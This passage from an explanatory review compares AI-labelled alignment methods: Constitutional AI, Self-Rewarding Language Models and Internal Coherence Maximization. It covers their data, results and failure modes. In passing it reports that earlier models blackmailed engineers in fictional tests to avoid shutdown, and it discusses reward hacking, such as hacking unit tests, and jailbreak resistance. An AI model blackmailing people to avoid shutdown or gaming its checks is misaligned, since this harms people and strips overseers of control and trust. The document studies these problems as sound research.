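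At 175B parameters, the general constitution did almost as well as the specific one on most of the traits. It did worst on statements in which an AI insists on its own identity, where the harmless answer was preferred nearly 60% of the time. Below 175B, it mostly failed to detect the traits. With a broader set of prompts, the general constitution produced a reward model that detected ordinary harmful answers better than one trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness.

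The nine sentences are less general than the study's description of this as learning from a single principle suggests. Three of them explicitly contrast humanity's interests with the AI's own or ask for an AI that desires only the good of humanity, which comes close to naming the traits in the test. This wording may also explain a side effect of the training, which is that the models declined to express a view when the researchers asked whether they would endorse welcoming immigrants. They said that people should decide or that they did not have opinions.

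Kundu and colleagues also found that a few sentences were enough to specify harmlessness to a very large model, but not to keep it useful. They trained one assistant only on labels generated with the general constitution, and another on those labels plus 97,706 human comparisons for helpfulness. The first became evasive after about 250 training steps, and crowdworkers found it less and less helpful, even though it had started from a model partly trained on human helpfulness labels. The second was nearly as helpful and harmless as a model trained with the original constitution.

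Their own main reservation is that a phrase like "good for humanity" leaves its interpretation to the model, which they expect to be "culture-bound" and to depend in some complex way on the pretraining data. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that this can favor perspectives common in the data, in ways that are hard to detect before deployment. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares constitutional principles to laws. A court can settle the meaning of an unclear law in public and give reasons, whereas a judge model settles the meaning of a principle each time it produces a label, usually without giving reasons.

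Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, measured how well individual principles match human choices. They gave Llama 3 8B 185 principles, one at a time, and had it choose between two answers in 1,800 conversations that people had already judged. Agreement averaged 57.8% and ranged only from 51.1% to 62.5% across principles. For helpfulness, the best principle was to choose "the better answer", which reached 68.5% even though it leaves the model to decide what "better" means.

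Positive wording helped a little. For example, a principle favoring the most reliable response tends to work better than one favoring the least unreliable. The odds of agreement were 27% higher for positively worded principles, an increase that takes agreement from 55% to about 61%. The comparison is between different principles, so differences in their subjects may account for some of the gap.

The researchers then trained one model on all 58 principles from an Anthropic constitution and another on a selection of 15. The model trained on 15 did at least as well as the other on two of three safety tests. Jailbreak resistance scores were 0.447 before training, 0.580 with 58 principles and 0.679 with 15. But when an AI judge compared the trained models' answers with the original model's, principle by principle, it preferred the trained models only 45.5% and 45.9% of the time. By this measure,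 training made the models follow the principles slightly less well on average.

Both models also showed much the same pattern across principles, scoring well on avoiding aggression and lowest on ethical sensitivity, one of the 15 principles the researchers kept. This may be because all the training conversations concerned harmful requests, so both models mainly learned to be cautious, whichever principles produced the labels. The low scores may also partly reflect errors by the judge, another copy of Llama 3 8B, which had matched human choices only modestly in the first experiment. Even so, the scores fit the earlier finding that reversing a written criterion changed only a minority of an AI judge's verdicts.

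The effect of who writes the principles is harder to test, because someone has to turn opinions into usable text. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to propose guidelines for AI behavior and vote on them. The researchers then used the votes to select guidelines, grouped and rewrote them by hand, and trained a model on the result. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, the model trained on this public constitution performed at least as well as the comparison model. That is encouraging for public participation, but similar performance could also mean that the model interpreted the two constitutions in much the same way. Kyrychenko and colleagues used the public's original statements in their study instead of the constitution, because researchers had modified the statements to write it.

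A rough calculation shows that a short constitution can't contain the whole signal. Sixteen sentences of English compress to a few thousand bits. The 135,296 human helpfulness labels in Constitutional AI could hold up to 135,296 bits, although noise and repetition make the real figure much lower. So few sentences can rival that many labels because the model has already learned from human text what words like "ethical" and "polite" usually mean. A constitution or a scoring rubric in a judge prompt can point the model to one of those meanings, but it works poorly for a concept the model doesn't recognize on its own. The words have the most influence when they settle a question the model would otherwise leave open, such as whether an AI should claim rights for itself.

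### Constitutions at AI companies in 2025 and 2026

Developers now write much longer documents. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behavior that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. It has about 20,000 words (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026, *Scaling Laws*), and Anthropic uses it in both supervised and reinforcement learning. Its listed authors include "several Claude models," so the text at the start of the pipeline is no longer written purely by humans.

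Other developers have adapted the idea to local values. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) gives the example of Apertus, a Swiss AI Initiative model whose developers used principles derived from Swiss constitutional values. It also notes that an attempt to apply Constitutional AI to the small Llama 3 8B ended in model collapse, which again suggests that the method depends on the strength of the underlying model.

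A 20,000-word document is too long to use as a list of comparison rules, and much of it explains the reasons behind the rules. Anthropic has therefore studied other ways to teach such a text, including model spec midtraining, in which one model generates varied documents that discuss and explain the specification, and another model trains on them. The human text is the source for a much larger body of synthetic text.

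*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) examines which kinds of training carry over to new situations. It uses fictional dilemmas in which earlier models had sometimes taken seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. In experiments on older Claude models, training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehavior on one such test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma. Training on documents about the constitution also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

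These experiments cover one type of misbehavior, and it is uncertain how many others would respond as well. In practice, the same written constitution can have a broad or narrow effect, depending on the training data developers make from it.

### Human inputs in Constitutional AI and its relatives

| Entry point | What people supplied | Evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Human-written text, from which the model learned what the principles mean | With the same principles, agreement with human harmlessness labels was 35.6% for a 7B judge and 45.7% for a 30B judge |
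| Earlier human labels | 135,296 helpfulness comparisons in Constitutional AI; Alpaca data, indirectly, in DLMA | Without helpfulness labels in the reward model, Kundu and colleagues' assistant became evasive |
| Prompts | 42,496 harmful prompts in Constitutional AI; 195 seed prompts in Dromedary; about 40,000 existing prompts per task in RLCD | A broader set of prompts improved detection of harmful answers in Kundu and colleagues' test |
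| Instructions or examples for the answering model | 16 critique principles in Constitutional AI; 16 principles and five examples in Dromedary; contrasting phrases in RLCD and DLMA | DLMA beat a version without contrasting prompts for its answers by 53% to 24% |
| Ranking rule or judge prompt | 16 comparison principles in Constitutional AI; the good and bad prompts in RLCD and DLMA | Nine general principles nearly matched 20 specific ones on most traits at 175B |
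| Filters and label strength | Limits of 40% to 60% on some labels in Constitutional AI; limits on the DLMA score | Less extreme answers in Constitutional AI |
| Checkpoint and stopping time | Researchers' choice of training length | Too much training produced stock phrases or evasive answers |
| Final evaluation | Crowdworkers in Constitutional AI; human raters in RLCD | Bai and colleagues rewrote principles after reading outputs; no separate test of the final ratings |

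## A model that grades its own answers: Self-Rewarding Language Models

In Constitutional AI, researchers finish the reward model before reinforcement learning begins, so it can't improve along with the assistant. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University tried to remove this limit by having one model both write and grade answers. If training improved its grading as well as its writing, each round would begin with better labels than the one before. They hoped this would let models improve beyond the level of human feedback. In a talk on the work, they also gave a more practical reason: people find answers harder to compare as they become longer and require more expertise.

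The experiment is old for this field, but later loops build on it. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), for example, reuses its judge prompt and its training examples for judging. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes a simplified version in which the model's log-probability for an answer replaces the written grade.

### The loop from M0 to M3

M0 is Meta's Llama 2 70B base model. The researchers fine-tune it on two kinds of seed data: questions with good answers, and answers with grades. The resulting model, M1, can both answer and grade. M1 produces the preference pairs that train M2, and M2 produces the pairs that train M3. Each round has four steps:

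1. A separate model writes new prompts, imitating examples from the seed data.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt, with enough randomness that they differ.
3. The same model grades each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5, and the researchers average the three grades.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest averages form a preference pair, and DPO trains the current model on all the pairs. If the two averages are equal, the researchers discard the pair.

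Yuan and colleagues count M1, M2 and M3 as three iterations, but M1 comes from ordinary supervised training. Their main results therefore cover only two rounds of self-grading.

The first of these rounds yielded 3,964 pairs from about 5,000 prompts. The second yielded 6,942, apparently from about 15,000, so the share of prompts that produced a usable pair fell from 79% to 46%. Yuan and colleagues don't explain the fall. M2 may have given all four answers the same average grade more often, which would leave the loop with less to learn from.

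### Five criteria and a worked example

The judge prompt tells the model to add one point for each of five criteria:

1. Relevance: the answer provides some information related to the question.
2. Coverage: it addresses a substantial part of the question.
3. Usefulness: it answers the basic elements of the question in a useful way.
4. Clarity: it is written from an AI assistant's perspective and is direct, comprehensive and well organized.
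5. Expertise: it is tailored to the user, shows expert knowledge and contains nothing extraneous.

The model writes a justification of up to 100 words before it gives the score. In one example from the seed data, a volunteer answers the question "Who are you?" by saying they are an enthusiastic human pretending to be an assistant. The model gives one point for relevance and none for anything else, partly because the answer doesn't come from an AI assistant's perspective. The answer was true, but it scored badly because the people who wrote the criteria had decided what an assistant should sound like.

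The example below shows how grades become a preference pair. The request, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, comes from a talk by Yuan and colleagues. The four answers begin in different ways, and their grades are invented for illustration.

| Answer | Three grades | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Explains gravity | 2, 1, 2 | 1.67 |
| Explains war | 1, 1, 2 | 1.33 |
| Describes the moon as a natural satellite | 3, 2, 3 | 2.67 |
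| Tells how people went to the moon | 4, 5, 4 | 4.33 |

The answer about people going to the moon becomes the preferred one and the answer about war the rejected one. DPO doesn't use the other two answers or the size of the gap between the scores, which is 3 points here. A gap of a third of a point, which can come from a one-point difference in a single grade, would produce a label of equal weight.

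Many of the real pairs may be closer to that second case. In one pair that Yuan and colleagues print, both answers give the same eight smartphone photography tips in almost the same order. The preferred answer also names three editing apps and ends with a short summary. A person might well prefer it, but probably not by much.

The rejected answers are nonetheless essential to the method. Yuan and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on 11,254 answers that had received a perfect 5, without any rejected answers. That model won 29% of comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%. This fits Geng and colleagues' finding that a model can learn from the difference between two answers.

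### Human data in the seed, the prompts and the checkpoints

The 3,200 seed answers come from an open dataset described by Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023) in *OpenAssistant Conversations*. More than 13,000 volunteers contributed to it by writing prompts and replies, rating them and ranking replies to the same prompt. The guidelines asked them for assistant replies that were polite, helpful, concise, friendly and attentive to safety. Köpf and colleagues warn that a small number of very active users supplied a significant share of the data. Most of the 270 respondents to a survey of contributors identified as male.

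Yuan and colleagues took this selection of seed data from *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. They used only English replies to an opening message, and kept those that the volunteers had ranked highest. So before M1 graded any answers, it had learned to imitate human-written answers that people preferred over others.

The judging examples also depend on the volunteers' rankings. The dataset contained no scores out of 5 or written justifications, so a model fine-tuned on the 3,200 answers generated both. The researchers kept its judgments only where the scores put the answers in the same order as the volunteers had. For example, if volunteers ranked the first of two replies higher, scores of 4 and 2 could be kept, but scores of 3 and 4 were discarded. The researchers also removed some examples with the most common score,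 which left 1,630 for training.

Without these judging examples, the model often failed to give a score in the right format, and the scores it did give clustered around 4. The first round therefore produced only 541 pairs instead of 3,964, and the second only 429. The resulting models still beat the baseline, but they were far behind the models trained with the examples, and the gap widened in the second round.

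It is less clear how much the examples improved the model's judgment. On held-out answers from the same dataset, they raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7% of pairs. But the rank correlation, which measures how well two orderings match on a scale from −1 to 1, rose only from 0.253 to 0.279. Ties could explain the discrepancy. A model that gives almost every answer a 4 can't reproduce a human ranking, and it may agree with humans on many more pairs just by spreading its scores out.

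The researchers generated new prompts with Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta had trained with over a million human annotations. They gave it eight example prompts at a time, usually six from the human-written seed data and two that a model had generated. Filters based on similarity, keywords and length kept the results varied but close in style to the seed prompts. The human annotations and seed prompts therefore influence what the self-rewarding model trains on, though they don't directly determine which answer is preferred.

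The loop could probably run without Llama 2-Chat. Yuan and colleagues tested whether M1, M2 and M3 could write new prompts from the human examples. All three succeeded in all 30 trials, although M2 and M3 also tended to start answering the prompts.

The researchers used Claude 2, an assistant from Anthropic, to help decide when to stop training. They saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and had Claude 2 compare each checkpoint's answers to 253 validation prompts with those of the previous checkpoint. Claude 2 had itself been trained with human feedback, so the choice of checkpoint brought in preferences from outside the loop, though nobody tested how much this mattered.

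### How the researchers chose the judge prompt

Yuan and colleagues tried several judge prompts before settling on the one with five additive criteria. They began with a prompt from *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, which also uses a five-point scale and has similar criteria, including completeness, expert knowledge and the perspective of an AI assistant. The main difference is that the model picks one of five described quality levels under the older prompt and adds up points under the newer one.

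The researchers tested both prompts on the model fine-tuned only on the 3,200 seed answers:

| Measure | Older prompt | Additive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ordered as people ordered them | 26.6% | 65.1% |
| Prompts with the whole ranking correct | 1.1% | 10.1% |
| Rank correlation with people | −0.18 | 0.25 |

Random guessing would order half the pairs correctly. Tied scores may partly explain why the model ordered only 26.6% correctly with the older prompt, but they can't explain the negative correlation, which means the model tended slightly to give higher scores to answers that people had ranked lower. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model struggled to break a multiple-choice judgment into smaller questions, which the additive prompt does for it.

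Both prompts look sensible. The researchers could tell which was better because they had human rankings to compare the scores with. Those rankings never appeared in a preference pair, but they determined which prompt produced the pairs. Using labels to choose a prompt is a form of training on them, even though a person makes the adjustment and no model weights change.

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, had measured how much this kind of choice can contribute. At the time, researchers often reported that a language model could learn a task from a handful of examples, after using many more labeled examples to find a good prompt. When Perez and colleagues chose prompts for factual questions using only five examples, the chosen prompts closed just 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. They concluded that examples used to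 choose a prompt should count toward the data a method needs. By that standard, *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, which Cho also co-wrote, also used the human rankings in its 541 held-out judging examples.

Choosing between two grading prompts adds at most one bit of information about what people prefer, but the choice affects every grade in the loop. The two rounds used about 20,000 task prompts in total, with four answers per prompt and three grades per answer, so the model produced roughly 240,000 grades, all using the same five criteria.

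The older prompt might not have ruined the loop, because training on the judging examples would have corrected some of its errors. Yuan and colleagues compared the prompts only before that training, so we don't know how the final models would have differed.

### Results and signs of drift

Yuan and colleagues measured progress mainly by using GPT-4 as a judge. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts, GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers also measured how often each model's grades agreed with the volunteers' rankings.

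| Measure | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Rank correlation with people | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.349 |
| Mean answer length, in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, M2 beat M1 by 55.5% to 11.7%, and M3 beat M2 by 47.7% to 12.5%, with the rest tied. The published version adds a fourth model, with a win rate of 22.97%. The win rate rose by 5.44, 5.06 and 2.53 points from one model to the next, and Yuan and colleagues expect the gains to level off.

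The model's grading improved even though the loop never added any new judging examples. Yuan and colleagues think the model became better at following instructions in general, including instructions to grade. The improvement doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, because the loop may only have made the base model's existing knowledge easier to use.

But the improvement is small. The 541 held-out examples cover about 190 prompts and somewhat more than 500 pairs, so the rise from 78.7% to 81.7% is around 15 pairs. More importantly, the volunteers wrote the answers in this test, whereas in the loop the model grades its own answers, which differ from the volunteers' and grew much longer. So the model can get better at ranking human answers while developing a harmful bias in how it grades its own.

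Length is the clearest warning sign. Answers became 2.3 times as long between M1 and M3, and M3's were about a quarter longer than GPT-4 Turbo's. The volunteers' guidelines asked for concise replies, and the judge prompt's fourth criterion mentions conciseness while its fifth forbids extraneous information. Longer answers aren't necessarily padded, but the trend conflicts with the instructions people wrote. The other criteria may have encouraged it, since a longer answer can cover more and show more expertise. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* attributes the growth to the judge's preference for length, and limits it by choosing the shortest of the answers with nearly the highest score.

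GPT-4's preference for longer answers makes it hard to know how much of the rising win rate reflects better answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers to the benchmark's prompts with answers it gave when told to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The concise answers won 22.9% of the time, and the detailed ones won 64.3%.

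The effect is smaller for weaker models. When asked for detail, GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 9.2%, close to M1's win rate, to 12.8%. M3's win rate is 10.5 points higher than M1's, so length probably explains only part of the gain. This comparison is rough because the two models may have lengthened their answers by different amounts. Dubois and colleagues later developed a corrected win rate, which estimates how often GPT-4 would prefer a model's answer if both answers were the same length. The win rates for M1, M2 and M3 don't include this correction.

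Human judgments offer some reassurance. "Self-Rewarding Language Models" compared each model with the baseline on 50 instructions. Three authors voted on each pair without knowing which model had written which answer, and later models had a larger advantage. But the sample is small, and the authors had a stake in the outcome. They could also often have guessed which answer came from M3 by its length.

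The gains were also uneven across tasks. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, the average score for writing, humanities and similar categories rose from 8.55 for M1 to 9.10 for M3. For mathematics, coding and reasoning, it rose only from 3.83 to 4.17. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the seed prompts, which include few reasoning tasks. They also suggest the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows.

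Scores on seven of nine standard benchmarks fell between M1 and M3. Accuracy dropped from 78.1% to 72.4% on an easy set of science questions, from 35.5% to 31.9% on factual questions, and from 60.3% to 57.7% on grade-school mathematics. A broad test of academic knowledge stayed level at about 69%. The researchers consider performance roughly maintained, and they note that several of these tests measure which fixed option a model assigns the highest probability, which is different from writing a good answer. Still, the losses are fairly consistent, and a developer who looked only at the win rate would have missed them.

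These results don't settle whether self-rewarding models drift away from what people want. Agreement with human rankings rose slightly, which is evidence against one kind of drift, but the answers also grew longer, which suggests they moved away from the written criteria. No one measured whether the answers became more alike. Yuan and colleagues call their findings preliminary because they ran few iterations on a single base model. They say they don't yet know whether reward hacking can occur in the loop, and that using one language model for rewards and another for evaluation needs closer analysis.

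"Self-Rewarding Language Models" includes no safety evaluation, and none of the judge prompt's five criteria mentions harm. If the criteria are read literally, a clear, expert guide to hacking a neighbor's wifi would score higher than a refusal. M1 may have learned some caution from the volunteers' answers, but nothing in the judge prompt specifically rewards the model for keeping it.

### Human inputs in Self-Rewarding Language Models

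| Entry point | What people supplied | Evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Human-written text behind Llama 2 70B | No separate test |
| Seed answers | 3,200 answers written by volunteers and ranked highest by them | No separate test |
| Judging examples | Human rankings used to select 1,630 generated judgments | 3,964 pairs in the first round, compared with 541 without them |
| Prompts | Seed prompts and, indirectly, the human feedback behind Llama 2-Chat | Researchers blame the seed prompts for smaller gains in mathematics, coding and reasoning |
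| Judge prompt | Five criteria, chosen by comparison with human rankings | 65.1% agreement with people, compared with 26.6% for an older prompt |
| Filters | Rules for new prompts and for discarding tied scores | No separate test |
| Checkpoint and stopping time | A stopping procedure based on Claude 2's comparisons | No separate test |
| Final evaluation | Authors' blind votes on 50 instructions, alongside GPT-4's verdicts | Votes favored later models, as GPT-4 did |

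## Labels chosen for consistency: Internal Coherence Maximization

The self-rewarding loop began with 3,200 human-written answers, and its developers used human rankings to choose its judge prompt and judging examples. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) uses none of these. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) gave a base model a set of unlabeled comparisons and a one-sentence description of the task. They searched for the labels that fit together best according to the model, then trained the model on them.

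They reason that a base model has already learned what people mean by words such as "helpful" and "true", so training only has to draw that knowledge out, which they call elicitation. Elicitation depends on salience, which is how readily a base model picks out a concept without seeing labeled examples of it.

### Scoring a set of labels

In ICM, every item is a claim that receives the label "true" or "false". A pair of answers becomes two claims, one that answer A is better than answer B and one that B is better than A. Wen and colleagues score a complete set of labels, D, with the formula

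U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is mutual predictability. To calculate it, they hide one label, show the base model all the other claims with their labels, and take the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the hidden label. They repeat this for every claim and add up the results. I(D) counts contradictions, and α sets the weight of predictability relative to them. They started with α at 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 to speed up the search.

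They illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. The reverse of claim 1.
3. Hacking unit tests (making a program pass its automatic checks by cheating) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. The reverse of claim 3.

Claims 1 and 2 can't both be true, and the same goes for claims 3 and 4. The table compares four ways to label the claims, using natural logarithms and invented probabilities.

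| Claims labeled true | Probability of each label, given the others | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) with α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 90% | −0.42 | 0 | −21 |
| 1 and 3 | 60% | −2.04 | 0 | −102 |
| 2 and 3 | 20% | −6.44 | 0 | −322 |
| All four | 95% | −0.21 | 4 | −14 |

The set that favors honesty and correct code scores highest among those without contradictions. Given a label that rates honesty as more harmless than lying, the model can easily predict the label for correct code. The set that favors lying and cheating also follows a single pattern, but its labels are harder to predict because that pattern conflicts with what the model has learned about the word "harmless". ICM can therefore distinguish a concept from its opposite without a labeled example.

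The last row shows a shortcut, where giving every claim the same label makes each label easy to guess. The two contradictions add 4 to I(D) because the formula counts each one in both orders, but that penalty is too small here to change the result. Wen and colleagues similarly found in practice that maximizing the score still left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly.

### Searching for the labels

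Checking every possible set of labels for a thousand claims would take far too long. ICM therefore builds up a good set gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim, preferably an unlabeled one with a logical link to a claim that already has a label. The search can also return to a labeled claim, which lets it correct earlier mistakes.
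3. Give the claim whichever label the base model finds more probable, given all the other labels.
4. If the new label contradicts another one, try every consistent combination for the two claims and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if it raises U(D). If it lowers U(D) by an amount d, keep it with probability exp(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the search.

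The temperature at step n is 10/(1 + 0.99 log n), with a minimum of 0.01. A change that lowers the score by 5 therefore has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step and a 6% chance at the hundredth. Accepting such changes early helps the search recover from a bad start. In a test on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, starting with only wrong labels moderately reduced the final accuracy.

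### Benchmark results and an attempt to reproduce them

Wen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 base models on labels from different sources and compared their accuracy on new examples:

| Task | ICM labels | Human-made labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca: which answer is more helpful and harmless | 68.0% | 65.5% (one annotator per pair) | 65.2% |
| TruthfulQA: whether an answer is true | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 81.9% |
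| GSM8K: whether a solution to a school math problem is correct | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 75.1% |

The Alpaca result matters most for preference training. ICM's lead over human labels is 2.5 points, or about 23 of the 933 test items. The correct answer in this test is the majority vote of four people, so the lead doesn't mean that the model judges helpfulness better than people do. ICM predicted the majority vote slightly better than a model trained on single annotators' labels did, perhaps because one person's labels contain more random error.

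ICM's errors aren't random. Wen and colleagues made other sets of labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had randomly placed errors, and models shown these did substantially worse. They suspect that ICM's labels work better because the labels match the model's understanding of the task. If so, training on these labels can't correct that understanding where it is wrong.

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, a group that includes one of the original ICM researchers, investigated which parts of ICM produce the gains. On Alpaca, showing the base model a single example with a random label brought its accuracy to within a point of its accuracy with correctly labeled examples. Even a mislabeled example shows the model what kind of question it has to answer. A simple procedure that enforced consistency and reused the model's predictions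 as new examples closed 83% to 100% of the gap between giving no examples and giving many correct ones. The Alpaca result is therefore stronger evidence of how much the base model already knew than of what ICM's search contributes.

They also found that the consistency rule used for TruthfulQA came from the correct labels, so the 90.9% is not a fully unsupervised result. Two answers to the same question had to receive the same label if both were true or both were false, and opposite labels otherwise. Wen and colleagues instead describe the rule as preventing two different answers from both being true. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its country's government, and the suggested answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The rule used requires these four to have the same label, so a model that can rule out one of them can rule out the other three.

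When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the official ICM code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labeled all 256 examples in the batch. They had confirmed with the original researchers that their settings matched, and they report that others had similar trouble. Someone with correct labels could have stopped the search near peak accuracy, but ICM is meant for cases where nobody has them, so the choice of when to stop is a serious weakness.

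Dataset size also matters. When they increased the training data from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples, correct labels improved accuracy by about 10 points, while their simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing and some collapsed to between 50% and 55%. They explain this difference by saying that the model learns something new in a large training run, which by definition doesn't happen in elicitation. They didn't test ICM at this size, partly because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of examples.

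### An assistant trained on 5,000 self-labeled pairs

Wen and colleagues also applied ICM to the kind of data that Anthropic uses to train its assistants. The task was to label 5,000 pairs of answers by whether "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B." Thousands of real conversations don't fit into one prompt, so the researchers measured predictability by training models instead. The Claude 4 Sonnet base model first labeled every pair. The researchers then split the pairs into groups, trained a model on all the groups but one, and had it relabel the remaining group. If two labels conflicted, they kept the one the model was more confident about. They repeated this process several times.

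The researchers trained a reward model on the final labels, then used it to train an assistant with reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained a second assistant using a reward model built from production-quality human labels. The first assistant matched the second on average, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding, where the researchers suspect the human labels were especially good. It also learned up to 2.5 times as fast on the chat categories.

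The scores came from a production reward model for Claude 4 Opus, which presumably reflects much human preference data. The experiment therefore shows that a model can meet much of Anthropic's existing standard without training on new human labels. It doesn't show that people would like the two assistants equally well, because no human raters compared them. Shared bias is also a risk. If Claude base models favor certain kinds of answers, the self-labeled assistant would learn to favor them too, and the Opus reward model might reward it for doing so.

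ICM did less well when the reward models were tested directly. On RewardBench, a benchmark of comparisons with known answers, the self-labeled Sonnet reward model was right 79% of the time, worse on average than the one trained on 5,000 human labels. On two difficult test sets, one for chat and one for mathematics, the human-labeled version reached 66% while most of the others scored close to chance. But training on 5,000 self-labeled pairs did beat training on 512 human-labeled ones, so ICM looks most useful when good human labels are scarce.

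### Eliciting a known concept and specifying a new one

Most of the human signal in ICM comes from the base model's training text. Askell and colleagues used the formula "helpful, harmless, and honest" for their example conversations in 2021. By 2025, people had written a great deal about it, and the web contained many conversations with chatbots whose developers had aimed for those qualities. The Claude 4 Sonnet base model probably learned from both. If so, its labels partly reflect the choices of earlier annotators, even though none of them labeled these 5,000 pairs.

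The task sentence specifies which of the model's many concepts to apply. The same pairs with the claim "Output A is funnier than Output B" should produce very different labels. The people who assemble the dataset also choose the comparisons, and any accidental pattern in them can affect the labels.

The consistency rule for preferences only rules out labeling A better than B while also labeling B better than A, so it favors no particular values. It is still essential on Alpaca, where the search without it almost always ended with every claim given the same label. On TruthfulQA, removing the rule rarely led to this and made the results only moderately worse.

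Wen and colleagues designed one task that ICM should fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun. The correct label always favored that poem, but the task description only asked which poem was better. ICM with Llama 70B did no better than random guessing.

The sun was a perfectly consistent pattern in the data, so a method that looked for any regular difference between the two poems could have found it. ICM didn't, because the base model doesn't associate the word "better" with the sun. Consistency can help a model apply a concept it already connects with the task, but the model can't use it to discover someone's unusual preference.

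This is the difference between eliciting a concept and specifying one. The base model, the task description and the poems contained essentially no information about which poem this person would prefer, so by the data processing inequality the labels couldn't contain more. A person would have to add the information, for example by putting "mentions the sun" in the task description or labeling a few pairs.

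Many decisions about how an assistant should behave combine the two. A base model has probably learned what a polite refusal looks like, but someone has to tell it whether a particular company wants its assistant to refuse questions about a competitor's products.

### When a different concept is more salient

In the sun-poem test, the model didn't associate the task with the right concept. A model can also know the right concept and apply another one. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether unsupervised methods follow the prompt when the data contains a more salient feature. It didn't test ICM itself, and the closest method it tested was bootstrapping, which repeatedly uses the model's predictions as examples for the next set of predictions. Bootstrapping produces labels about as accurate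 as ICM's with much less computation. Most of the other methods look for a pattern in the model's internal activity that separates true claims from false ones.

One dataset consisted of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each had a label for factual correctness and an unrelated label for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's predictions matched the leaning labels better than the correctness labels. The same was true when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, except for combinations of many probes of one particular type.

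The results were similar for online comments. Most methods identified toxic comments at least as well as sexually explicit ones, even when the prompt asked for the explicit ones. The exception was bootstrapping, the method most like ICM, which followed the prompt in this test but not in the previous one.

Canavan and colleagues also added misleading cues to pairs of math solutions. In one version, the prompt said a professor had given an answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Unusual punctuation in one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers think the professor's opinion lowered accuracy most because it was the most salient cue. However, they infer salience from these same results, so their explanation can't yet be used to predict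 failures.

The tests so far have correct answers. Canavan and colleagues also ran a test that mixed math solutions with political claims about what society ought to do. They had edited the claims to remove anything objectively right or wrong. A good method would give very high or low scores to the math solutions and middling scores to the political claims. To check this, they calculated the share of the total variation in scores that came from differences among the math scores. That share would be close to 100% if all the political claims received the same middling score, and 50% if the two kinds of claims received the same range of scores.

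Every unsupervised method stayed below 60%, even though some were good at telling correct math solutions from incorrect ones. Their confidence was roughly the same for contested political claims as for arithmetic. A summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), adds that bootstrapping labeled all the politically liberal answers correct. The prompt presented each question and claim for the model to judge as true or false, without asking for liberal answers.

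These experiments used Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters and didn't include methods that fine-tune the model, so larger models or ICM itself might do better. But anyone using such a method on a preference dataset without human labels would have little chance of noticing this kind of mistake, because the labels would be consistent and the model would be confident in them.

### Can coherence rule out false or unwanted labels?

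Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why methods like ICM work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability under the pretrained model:

coherence = log p(answer 1) + log p(answer 2 | answer 1) + log p(answer 3 | answers 1 and 2) + …

ICM uses a similar measure, in which the model predicts each answer from all the others instead of only the earlier ones. Maximizing coherence means finding the complete set of answers to which the model assigns the highest probability. ICM adds no human labels, but Qiu and colleagues argue that the supervision is already in the pretrained model, which has learned from a vast amount of human text.

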